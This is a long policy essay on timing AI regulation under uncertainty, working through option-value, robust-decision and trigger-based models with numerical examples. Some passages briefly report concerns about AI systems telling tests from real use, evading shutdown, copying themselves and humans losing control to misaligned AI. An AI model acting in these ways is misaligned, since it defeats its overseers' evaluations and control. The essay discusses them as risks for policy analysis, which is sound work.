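Waiting looks worse when harm can arrive in the meantime. Suppose a precaution costs 5 and would prevent a loss of 100 from a risk that has a 10% chance of being real. Buying the precaution today costs 5 and saves 10 on average.

If the ministry waits a year, a real risk may strike first. Call the probability of that h. If nothing has struck and the ministry has learned the truth, it buys the precaution only if the risk is real. If it has learned nothing, it buys the precaution anyway, since the remaining risk still justifies the price in the cases below. The average cost of waiting is:

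- loss if the risk strikes first: 0.1 × h × 100
- precaution after learning that the risk is real: q × 0.1 × (1 − h) × 5
- precaution after learning nothing: (1 − q) × (1 − 0.1h) × 5

These add up to 5 + 9.5h − 4.5q. The 9.5 is the 0.1 chance that the risk is real times the 95 the ministry would lose by being late. The 4.5 is the 0.9 chance that the risk is not real times the 5 the ministry would save by finding that out. Waiting is cheaper than paying 5 today if 4.5q is greater than 9.5h, which means q must be more than about 2.1 times h.

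| Decision | What could go wrong in the year | Chance of learning the truth that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release | Value falls by a tenth | above about 2% |
| Irreversible release | Value falls by a tenth, and a 20% chance of losing the option | above about 6.5% |
| Precaution | A real risk strikes with probability 2% | above about 4% |
| Precaution | A real risk strikes with probability 20% | above about 42% |

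To justify waiting, a ministry in the last row would need a nearly even chance of getting a clear answer within twelve months. Few of the most important AI questions have anything close to that chance.

### When the evidence is slow

A slow signal weakens the case for waiting in both examples, but it favors opposite actions. If there is no chance of learning anything, the company should release the system today, because 10 is more than 9, and the ministry should buy the precaution today. When better evidence about AI isn't coming, the decision has to rest on present probabilities and on what is at stake. The lack of evidence is then not in itself a reason for caution or for holding off regulation, though some people treat it as one.

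Irving expects no decisive answer before it is too late, so his q is close to zero, but he would pause AI development because he puts the chance of disaster at 50%. In the release example, a 50% chance of harm makes the release worth −50 today, so the company should hold back whether or not it expects to learn more. Someone who shared Irving's pessimism about evidence but thought disaster was far less likely could reasonably want to continue development.

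Small values of q also mean very long waits. If nothing changes from one year to the next, a company that was right to wait in the first year is right to keep waiting until it gets an answer. With a 2% chance of an answer each year, it would wait 50 years on average.

In practice the company would learn from years without a result. Suppose it thinks its research programme is equally likely to be useful, with a 20% chance each year of revealing the truth, or useless, with no chance at all. At first q is 10%. Each year without a result makes it more likely that the programme is useless, which lowers q. After 11 such years q has fallen to 1.6%, below the threshold of 1/54, and the company should stop waiting and release. If it also had a 20% chance each year of losing the option, it should stop waiting after four years. A regulator who says she is waiting for evidence should therefore be able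 to name the research she is waiting for and say how many years without a result she would tolerate.

### Irreversibility on both sides

In the early papers on forests, the only irreversible option was to build, but AI policy usually has two irreversible options. A company may be unable to withdraw a technology once people depend on it or have copied it, and a government may be unable to withdraw a rule.

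Pollution policy poses the same choice between acting now and waiting for evidence. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through an example in which a policy to end some emissions costs $2 billion, which nobody can recover. Each ton of the pollutant is expected to do $20 of damage a year for as long as it stays in the environment. In ten years people will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, by $0.5 billion.

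Pindyck then compares adopting the policy now with waiting ten years. Waiting saves $1.330 billion on average, because it postpones the spending and may avoid it altogether. But it also adds $1.243 billion of expected damage, so the net benefit of waiting is $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, making the damage harder to reverse, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now.

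Greater uncertainty can make waiting the better choice. When Pindyck changes the possible damage from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, the average stays the same, but waiting becomes worth $506 million more than acting immediately. Only the good outcome matters to this choice, because if the damage turns out to be high, the government will adopt the policy whether or not it waited. If the damage turns out to be zero, a government that waited has avoided wasting $2 billion. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

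That principle should not carry over to the worst AI risks. It depends on the government still being able to act after the bad news arrives, when waiting has caused only ten years of extra pollution. If the bad news is the catastrophe itself, as in the precaution example, the size of the loss matters a great deal. If the precaution takes years to have any effect, the chance to act can also pass before the harm occurs.

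In a later survey, *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2006) notes that uncertainty about a tipping point favours earlier and stronger action. But he adds that this doesn't show how strong the action should be, and asks whether countries should cut greenhouse gas emissions to their 1930 level.

Rules can also be hard to undo. *Regulatory real options*, from the CGO, a US policy research centre, gives this as one of three reasons for treating regulation like the investment in the factory. The others are that a rule's effects are uncertain and that a government can delay the decision, which the CGO considers the most important. To show how rarely rules change, it cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations have never been updated, as well as the USA Patriot Act of 2001. Some of the surveillance powers in that law were due to expire in 2005, but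 Congress made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the rest. The Patriot Act is better evidence than the Deloitte figure, because Congress removed or postponed an end date it had set itself, while some of the rules that were never updated may still work well.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Suppose the ministry in the precaution example can repeal the precaution after a year, having spent only 0.5 of the 5. If it learns that the risk is unreal, it saves the other 4.5. Acting now then costs 5 − 4.05q on average, and waiting is better only if q is more than about 21 times h. For a risk with a 2% chance of striking in the year, being able to repeal the precaution raises the threshold from 4% to 42%, which strengthens the case for acting early.

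This works only if the ministry would actually repeal the rule and the rule doesn't block the evidence. A ban on deploying a system may stop everyone from finding out that it was harmless. In that case, q under the ban is close to zero, the ban costs nearly the full 5, and the ability to repeal it is worth almost nothing.

### Learning over time, from use or from a pilot

Economists who have modelled the timing of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about where evidence comes from.

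Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it comes with time. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Any sector that has switched by then may be unable to switch back. As each year passes without a disaster, a planner acting for the whole of society becomes more confident that there won't be one. A sector should switch once:

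this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × lasting loss if stuck

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors that have switched to the technology will then be unable to switch back, and will suffer damage of one to five times what they produce. If no disaster has appeared, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors where little could go wrong should switch first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace. If output grows by 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old one, the last sectors switch after about 40 years.

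If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth delays full adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and faster growth makes a short delay matter less relative to later gains. The delay applies mainly to the dangerous sectors. By their formula, the safest sectors should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and about 18 with the slower one. Where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth brings adoption forward.

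Their answer also depends heavily on how quickly a disaster would show itself. With the slower technology, their formula gives these dates for full adoption:

| Average time for a disaster to appear, if there is one | Years until every sector should have switched |
|---|---|
| 2 years | about 12 |
| 20 years | about 43 |
| 200 years | about 27 |

A planner waits longest when a danger would take a moderate time to appear. If it would appear within two years, she can soon rule it out when nothing happens. If it would take 200 years, she waits less, because she learns little by waiting and the risk in any one year is small.

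Nobody has good estimates of most of these numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. Their equations require the new technology's growth rate to stay below the 4% discount rate, which rules out the explosive growth that some AI forecasters expect. They also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology.

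Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects that last assumption, which he calls "lab learning", and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in a first period, then chooses again in a second. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second choice equals her first-period adoption level as a share of full adoption.

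The table applies his model to a technology whose full adoption yields benefits of 100 per period and causes damage of 300 if the technology is harmful. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile on average if the chance of harm is below a third. The last column assumes a laboratory that would find a real danger half the time.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption, no learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
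|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |

If adoption is reversible, even the more pessimistic planner should adopt fully. She expects to lose 5 in the first period, but knowing afterwards whether to continue is worth 58.5. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing moves both planners towards partial adoption. The optimist holds back because she could not abandon the technology if it proved harmful, and the pessimist adopts some of a technology she would otherwise have refused. If a laboratory can provide the evidence instead, both should wait for it, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

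In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments over a pause because he doubts that laboratories can predict harm that depends on how people respond. He accepts that they work well for drugs and building materials. But generative AI, for example, may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from studying, and over several years it may also give them better ways to learn. A short trial would detect only the first effect. Models that can distinguish tests from real use strengthen his case, because they make laboratory evidence less reliable.

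His argument works best for harms that a society can survive and correct, such as the lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks he has in mind. In his model, the worst result of a first period of full adoption is damage of 300, after which the planner can choose again. Learning by doing works much less well for a system that could end human control over the future, because the planner would discover the harm only as it happened and could not choose again.

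Companies have to decide when to adopt AI, knowing that what they install today may soon be out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, waiting to see how good next year's models are, and running a pilot. The pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the firm skills it can use later. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI, and his numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

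In one of his examples, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as capable. If a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement, deploying is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the firm builds a system that can easily swap in new models and capture four-fifths of the improvement, deploying is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make AI more valuable while still giving a firm a reason to delay full deployment.

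Greater uncertainty about future models raises the value of both waiting and piloting, since a firm can decline to deploy if progress disappoints. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. An impressive demonstration that teaches the firm nothing about its own data or staff is no better than waiting. Tewari assumes the firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, which real firms don't. He also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm, so his results can't show whether a pilot is safe for the public.

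A government could combine parts of all three models by allowing limited use of AI where the effects are reversible, and keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses until there is better evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar scheme, called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where AI could do little damage may adopt it freely, and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this is better than leaving firms alone if firms bear only part of the damage they cause. But the regulator has to know roughly which uses are dangerous, and a general-purpose model released for harmless uses may also be available for harmful ones.

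### Early precaution or later regulation

The case for early precaution is strongest when harm could be irreversible and could arrive before the evidence does. The harm doesn't have to be likely, as the example of the precaution that costs 5 shows. Private companies also have too little reason to wait. A firm that would bear only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt AI earlier than it should, especially when the public would bear most of it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from AI disinformation that harms democracy.

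People who would delay regulation can point to equally real harms from acting early. An early rule may address the wrong problem and then stay in force for decades. It can deprive people of benefits already supported by good evidence, and it may prevent the use that would have shown where the harm lies. In separate work on regulating innovation, Gans finds that liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Courts award damages once they know what went wrong, so they don't have to guess as regulators do when writing rules in advance.

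Liability also has limits. It can't deter a company from risking more harm than the company could pay for, and nobody can sue after human extinction. It can also discourage innovation as much as a rule does. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend liability to more companies. Postponing a decision also leaves companies uncertain about the rules. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) suggests that stable and credible policy may do more for investment than tax incentives, since firms that can't predict the rules have a reason to delay investing.

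When to act depends on the measure. Sarma and colleagues would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, without waiting for observed harm. Help for workers can wait for actual changes in employment and productivity, because a government that starts late can still compensate people who lost their jobs, though it can't compensate people killed by an engineered disease.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments facing the evidence dilemma should make a radical effort to keep their options open. They recommend that governments now build the capacity to govern AI, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. A government with expert staff and legal powers in place could act quickly when evidence arrived.

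The release example gives a rough idea of what such capacity is worth. With a 10% chance of learning the truth, waiting a year is worth 14.4 if the option is sure to survive and 11.5 if there is a 20% chance of losing it, so the decision-maker should pay up to 2.9 to eliminate that risk. With no chance of learning anything, she should release the system today and pay nothing. Money spent on keeping options open is therefore partly wasted unless someone also funds the research that would show which option to take.

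## Choosing actions that hold up across different futures

A government that has decided to build up its capacity still has to choose what to prepare for. Safeguards for existing models are the most urgent need if AI could transform the world within two years, but training a generation of researchers may do more good if the change will take twenty. If the government had a forecast it trusted, it could work out the average result of each plan and pick the best. Without such a forecast, it can check how each plan would turn out in many futures and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them.

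### Robust decision making

In April 1982 a British task force set out on a two-month voyage to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. RAND had put a lot of work into computer simulations of combat, and sceptics on its staff challenged the model-builders to predict the war before the ships arrived. The model-builders declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody trusted.

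One approach is to use a model to find out what would make a plan fail. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed this idea into a method called robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, a phrase they took from a talk by Kenneth Arrow. They call a plan robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

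Analysts start by listing the available actions, the uncertainties that decision-makers can't control, and the measures different people would use to judge the results. They also describe how the actions and uncertainties might produce those results, usually in a computer model. For example, analysts at a ministry considering licences for large AI models might combine ten possible dates for transformative AI, ten possible gaps between domestic and foreign companies, and ten levels of danger to make 1,000 futures.

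They run the licensing plan through all 1,000 futures and pick out those in which it does badly. They then use a statistical program to find what those futures have in common. They might find that most failures occur when foreign companies are less than a year behind, whatever the date. The ministry would then know that its plan depends more on foreign competitors than on timelines. It could revise the plan, perhaps by adding an offer of mutual inspections, and test it again.

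Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They first tested fixed near-term policies, from staying on the present course to a crash effort, and found none robust. After rejecting several more candidates, they arrived at a plan that sets environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost gets too high. This plan did well across a wide range of futures under four sets of values.

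RAND experts standing in for interested groups then imagined surprises that would break with current trends, and the team tested the plan against those too. The plan was still inadequate in a few futures, which Lempert and colleagues described so that decision-makers could see the risk they would be taking. They did not recommend the plan as real policy, because their model left out too much detail and the real interested groups had not taken part.

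Lempert (2025) argued in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that trying to predict the future can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems like climate change. One danger is that opponents of a policy can attack the forecast behind it without discussing the policy itself. An AI law justified by a 10% chance of catastrophe would be easy to attack this way, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject any such number as a basis for policy.

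### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

The simplest version of the method needs only a small table. Suppose a funder can spend its budget on a crash programme to make current AI models safer, on slowly building up a field of researchers, or on a split between the two. AI could become transformative early (within three years), in the middle period, or late (after 15 years). The payoffs are invented and measure how much good the money does.

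| Action | Early | Middle | Late | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 80 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Slow field-building | 5 | 50 | 90 | 5 | 75 |
| Split | 50 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

To choose by expected value, the funder weights each payoff by the probability of that future. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the split is worth:

0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 + 0.3 × 60 = 51

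Field-building is worth 48.5 and the crash programme 39, so the split is best. If the funder moves half of the probability of early arrival to late arrival, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. Field-building is then worth 61.25 and the split only 52.5.

Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. The funder finds each action's lowest payoff and chooses the action where that payoff is highest. Here that action is the split, which never yields less than 45.

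Minimax regret, proposed by another statistician, Leonard Savage, looks at how far each action falls short of the best one available in the same future. If AI arrives late, the crash programme yields 10 and field-building would have yielded 90, so the crash programme's regret is 80. The funder chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. This is again the split, with a maximum regret of 30.

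Maximin can be far too cautious. If the funder could also choose an action worth 46 in every future, maximin would favor it over the split, even though it gains only 1 point if AI arrives in the middle period and loses 4 if AI arrives early and 14 if it arrives late. Minimax regret would still favor the split, because the new action's largest regret is 44, which is higher than the split's.

People who can't agree on probabilities can also work out which probabilities would give each action the highest expected value. If the chance of middle arrival stays at 40%, the split is best whenever the chance of early arrival is between about 27% and 45%. Below that range field-building is best, and above it the crash programme is. Two advisers who put early arrival at 30% and 40% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would choose the split. If they put it at 20% and 30% instead, the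 first would choose field-building and the second the split.

Revising the plan can make such disagreements matter less. The split's regret is largest, at 30 points, when AI arrives early or late. Suppose the funder hires people who can switch between urgent safety work and long-term research, and this raises the early payoff to 60 and the late one to 70 but lowers the middle one to 42. The largest regret then falls to 20. The flexible split is also the best choice for any chance of early arrival between about 20% and 51%, so more people could support it without changing their forecasts.

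### Hidden probabilities and irrelevant options

A critic can object that maximin and minimax regret still rely on judgments about probability, because someone has to decide which futures to put in the table. If the funder leaves out early arrival as too far-fetched, field-building becomes the best action in every remaining future. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, without anyone having to defend that estimate.

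Counting futures raises the same problem. Analysts often look for the plan that keeps regret below some limit in the most futures. With a limit of 30, the split passes in all three. If the limit is 20, it passes only in the middle one, while the crash programme and field-building each pass in two. If the analysts then divide late arrival into "2042 to 2060" and "after 2060", with the same payoffs in both, field-building passes in three futures out of four, even though only the number of columns has changed and nothing about AI has.

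In 2000 David Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. They ran it on 1,611 futures, chosen to be as different as possible while still fitting past economic data. Because of that selection, doing well in 80% of the futures would not mean a policy had an 80% chance of doing well. Combining taxes and subsidies was the most robust choice whether they counted futures or used minimax regret, and this agreement makes the result more convincing than either test alone would.

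Defenders of the method reply that its users can make the hidden probabilities explicit. They can publish the range of probabilities in which each plan is best, as with the 27% and 45% above, or test the plans against several experts' distributions. They can also let opponents add futures they think are missing. These replies are good ones for any future that somebody has thought of. Imagining surprises, as the RAND experts did, helps a little with the rest.

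The other well-known objection applies only to minimax regret. Suppose the funder learns of an emergency programme that would yield 140 if AI arrives early and lose 10 otherwise. The programme raises the best possible result in the early future from 80 to 140, so every other action now has a larger regret in that future.

| Action | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 80 | 80 |
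| Slow field-building | 75 | 135 |
| Split | 30 | 90 |
| Emergency programme | – | 100 |

The funder should now switch from the split to the crash programme, although it does not intend to choose the emergency programme and the payoffs of the other actions have not changed. Under maximin, or under expected value with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it would stay with the split.

The new option is arguably relevant, since it shows that there is more to gain from early arrival than the funder had thought. That might explain why people feel more regret, but it is a weak reason to change plans. Before calculating regret, the funder would do better to remove options it could never carry out. It can then check whether its choice changes when it drops each option it didn't choose in turn. If the choice changes, the funder should use minimax regret only to show the trade-off and decide on other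 grounds.

Minimax regret also takes no account of how unlikely a future is. Suppose we add a future in which only the crash programme prevents a catastrophe, with a payoff of 10,000. The funder would have to choose the crash programme even if that future had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about people multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but minimax regret doesn't discount the loss by its probability at all. For catastrophic risks, it is safer to use a rough range of probabilities and check whether the choice changes within it.

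### Hedging against early arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of advanced AI. He would give early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society give it too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging, though he admits that it is hard to see all of their work.

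Ord also warns that if transformative AI takes longer, it will arrive in a different world. By 2035, the leading companies and core technologies may be different. China may have built up its own chip industry in response to American export controls, or invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's largest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, and voters might support AI laws that no politician would propose today. Plans tailored to the present government or today's leading companies may be of little use by then. Ord would therefore be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is in charge now. He would also be careful about predictions that could discredit the people who made them if 2035 comes without transformative AI.

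Ord's main example of a slow project is a book. An author needs about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, get it published and then wait a year or more for people to act on it. Ord sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first. If that would make the book useless, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise have been. This loss is small compared with the differences between projects, since someone's best project is often worth several times as much as their second best.

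If a book that comes out in time would do three times as much good as the writer's best short project, writing it is the better choice as long as the chance of arrival within five years is below two-thirds. Ord adds that short projects on AI safety may be worth more now than later, because few people are doing them yet. If that doubles the value of the short project, the limit falls to one-third. Writing the book is then still the better choice at Ord's 20%, but not at 50%. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

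Ord wrote this before METR's November report. Someone who now agrees with Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027 should discount a five-year project much more heavily than he did. Ord's own successes don't help much with that decision. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and in 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity pledge that more than 10,000 people have since joined. Both had time to succeed because transformative AI did not arrive, and a project that starts in 2026 may not have as much time.

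A group can hedge without each member dividing their time. Someone who is good at training students can do only that while a colleague works on safeguards for next year's models, and a funder or career adviser can watch the balance between the two. Someone planning their own savings or career has to hedge alone. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz advises readers to prepare both for enormous disruption in 2027 and for a 2029 in which most things look normal.

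### Policies that depend on timelines

Sarma and colleagues sort government policies by whether they make sense only if AI arrives early or only if it arrives late. They begin with the common argument that governments should plan for early arrival because being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. If dangerous systems arrive in the early 2030s and nobody has built safeguards, the harm will be severe and obvious. If they arrive in 2050, governments will have hired experts and built testing facilities earlier than they needed to, but both will still have been useful.

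That argument works for experts and testing facilities, but less well for strict rules. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers over start-ups that can't. They can also block open-source developers and prevent people from using AI to defend against attacks. Governments easily overlook the research that a rule discouraged, because nobody can count it.

The RAND researchers recommend giving priority to measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. Governments can hire technical staff, develop the ability to test AI systems, track what AI can do, and support forums for international coordination. AI companies can invest in safety research, and research funders can pay for better forecasting and measurement. Other policies depend more on timing. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon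 make sense mainly if transformative AI arrives early, while waiting to see how workers fare makes sense mainly if it arrives late. The researchers want governments to state such assumptions openly.

Different departments can also plan for different dates. Sarma and colleagues propose that security agencies assume the earlier plausible dates, because discovering a dangerous capability too late does much more harm than building a testing programme too early. Support for research and training should continue whatever the current forecast, since repeatedly stopping and restarting it would waste money. Help for displaced workers can wait for actual job losses only if the programmes to deliver it are already in place, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation. Retraining might also be less useful if AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, since there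 might be few new jobs to retrain for.

Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the robust measures on RAND's list won't be ready in time if the company leaders who forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029 are right. A new testing institute that takes four years to recruit its staff would do well in most futures and poorly in the first, much like field-building in the table. The researchers therefore advise governments to start at once and do the quickest things first. They sorted the policies by argument and didn't test them in simulated futures, so a government would still need to look for the conditions under which each one fails.

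### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that work under different views of AI, but they would rule out some measures most favoured by people worried about superintelligence. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through society over decades. They argue policymakers should focus on resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage when something unexpected goes wrong. Examples include better defences against hacking, monitoring of how AI systems fail, and more technical expertise in government.

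"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a few companies' systems, so that one flaw could affect millions of users. Society would then be less resilient to the ordinary harms the paper expects.

The disagreement depends as much on the size of the possible loss as on probabilities. Suppose restricting powerful models to a few companies is worth 60 if superintelligence is close and −20 if AI is a normal technology, while resilience is worth 20 in the first case and 30 in the second. Restriction has the higher expected value only if the chance that superintelligence is close is above about 56%. If the payoffs in that future are ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 11%. The minimax regret choice also switches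 from resilience to restriction, because the largest regret from choosing resilience rises from 40 to 400, while the largest regret from choosing restriction stays at 50.

Resilience is a strong choice against harms that people can recover from, such as fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment. It is much less convincing as the only protection against human extinction, since nobody would be left to recover. Someone who considers extinction a serious possibility can still support most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because better defences against hacking would also make it harder for a hostile AI system to gain control of important computers. They would disagree mainly about open models and restrictions on who may build the most capable systems.

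Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the point that an AI model's dangerous skill in the laboratory doesn't automatically give attackers an advantage, because practical obstacles may stop them from using it. Even people who worry about superintelligence can use this argument. A government can add to those obstacles without knowing when the next model will arrive.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on what to do next

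Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Narayanan in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), spoke with Ege Erdil in November 2026. Their host, Dwarkesh Patel, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems that improve it further. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

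Erdil doubts that, with a fixed supply of chips and data, better AI systems could keep making research much more efficient for long enough to make ten years of progress in about six months. He thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too weak to justify a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects much faster progress afterwards.

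Even so, both think the situation is extreme enough at either probability that society needs a plan that makes sense. Their disagreement matters for some parts of that plan but not others. The table uses the funder's payoffs and treats an intelligence explosion before 2029 as early arrival. It keeps the chance of middle arrival at 40% and uses 55% for Kokotajlo's "above 50%".

| Action | Expected value at 20% (Erdil) | Expected value at 55% (Kokotajlo) |
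|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 32 | 56.5 |
| Slow field-building | 57 | 27.3 |
| Split | 52 | 48.5 |
| Flexible split | 56.8 | 53.3 |

If Erdil and Kokotajlo had separate budgets, their disagreement would matter a lot, because one should fund field-building and the other the crash programme. If they shared a budget and chose the flexible split, Erdil would lose only 0.2 points compared with his favourite, and Kokotajlo would lose 3.2. Each would lose at least 25 points by accepting the other's favourite. They could therefore agree on the flexible split without settling who is right about 2029.

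A pause in AI development is harder to agree on. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless someone slows the AI companies substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Suppose a pause is justified if the chance of losing control is above 10%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 55%, so a pause would be justified if an explosion had more than an 18% chance of leading to loss of control. With Erdil's estimate of 20%, that chance would have to be above 50%. Agreeing on the odds of an explosion would not be enough to settle whether to pause, because Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well future AI systems would treat people and how much can be learned from the fact that today's systems mostly seem nice.

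People with very different AI forecasts can still agree on some measures, such as better security at AI companies. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Better security would still be useful if the explosion were ten years away. Stopping research until the security is ready would require companies to give up much more, and the case for it depends more on how soon the explosion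 is likely to come.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty. The two halves of any split plan can therefore work against each other. A government might fund a crash programme to stay ahead of China in case AI arrives early, and patient diplomacy in case it arrives late. If the programme convinces China that a treaty is a trick, the diplomacy will be worth much less than it would alone, and the split will be worth less than the average of its parts suggests.

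## Setting triggers for action in advance

A government that prepares for both early and late arrival of advanced AI will eventually have to decide which one it is facing. It can wait for the evidence before debating that question, or settle part of it now by writing a trigger. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a stated action or review. It lets people act on good but inconclusive evidence because they have already agreed how to respond to it.

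### Adaptive pathways and if-then commitments

Flood planners used triggers before AI policymakers did. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method and tried it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. Planners work out the conditions under which each possible measure would stop meeting its goal, and roughly when those conditions would arise in different scenarios. They identify which measures could replace it and chart the possible sequences. They start with measures that keep good options open, and decide in advance what to monitor and which readings will trigger the next step.

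Suppose a dyke can cope with 30 centimetres of sea-level rise and a replacement would take 12 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the planners must order the new dyke when the rise reaches 18 centimetres. If it rises by 2 centimetres a year, they must order it at 6 centimetres. They have to agree on what the dyke can withstand, how long building takes and how fast the sea is rising now, but not on the sea level in 2100.

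AI policy has a similar device, the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises that if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will have specified protections in place, or delay the model until they are ready. Several leading AI companies have published such policies since 2023.

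These commitments can win support from people who disagree about the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median sceptic put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, but at 1% if testers found by 2030 that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. If a measure would remove this risk at a cost of 0.5% of the loss from a catastrophe, the sceptic would reject it today but accept it after such a finding. She gives the finding only a 1% chance, so the promise has a very small expected cost for her. The median concerned participant, who put the risk at 20%, would rather adopt the measure now, but can accept the promise as second best if the measure would still work after the finding.

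### How strong the evidence has to be

A simple rule gives the point at which acting becomes worthwhile:

act if probability of the danger × loss that acting would avoid > cost of acting

For the precaution that costs 5 and prevents a loss of 100, the threshold is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If the ministry starts so late that it can prevent only 40 of the 100, the threshold rises to 12.5%. If the action is irreversible, its cost should also include any quasi-option value lost.

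The rule shows how much evidence a trigger needs. If the ministry now puts the probability of danger at 2%, a test result with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 would raise it to 5%. Raising it to 95%, which might end the public argument, would take a ratio of 931. If the ministry waited for a result that decisive, it would ignore a great deal of evidence that already justifies the precaution.

When evidence is weak, triggers cause false alarms, and a stricter trigger causes fewer of them but misses more real dangers. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real and the ministry can set its trigger at a low, medium or high test score. The invented figures below show how often the trigger would fire at each setting. The average cost of a setting is 5 times the chance of an alarm, plus the loss from a missed danger times the chance of missing one.

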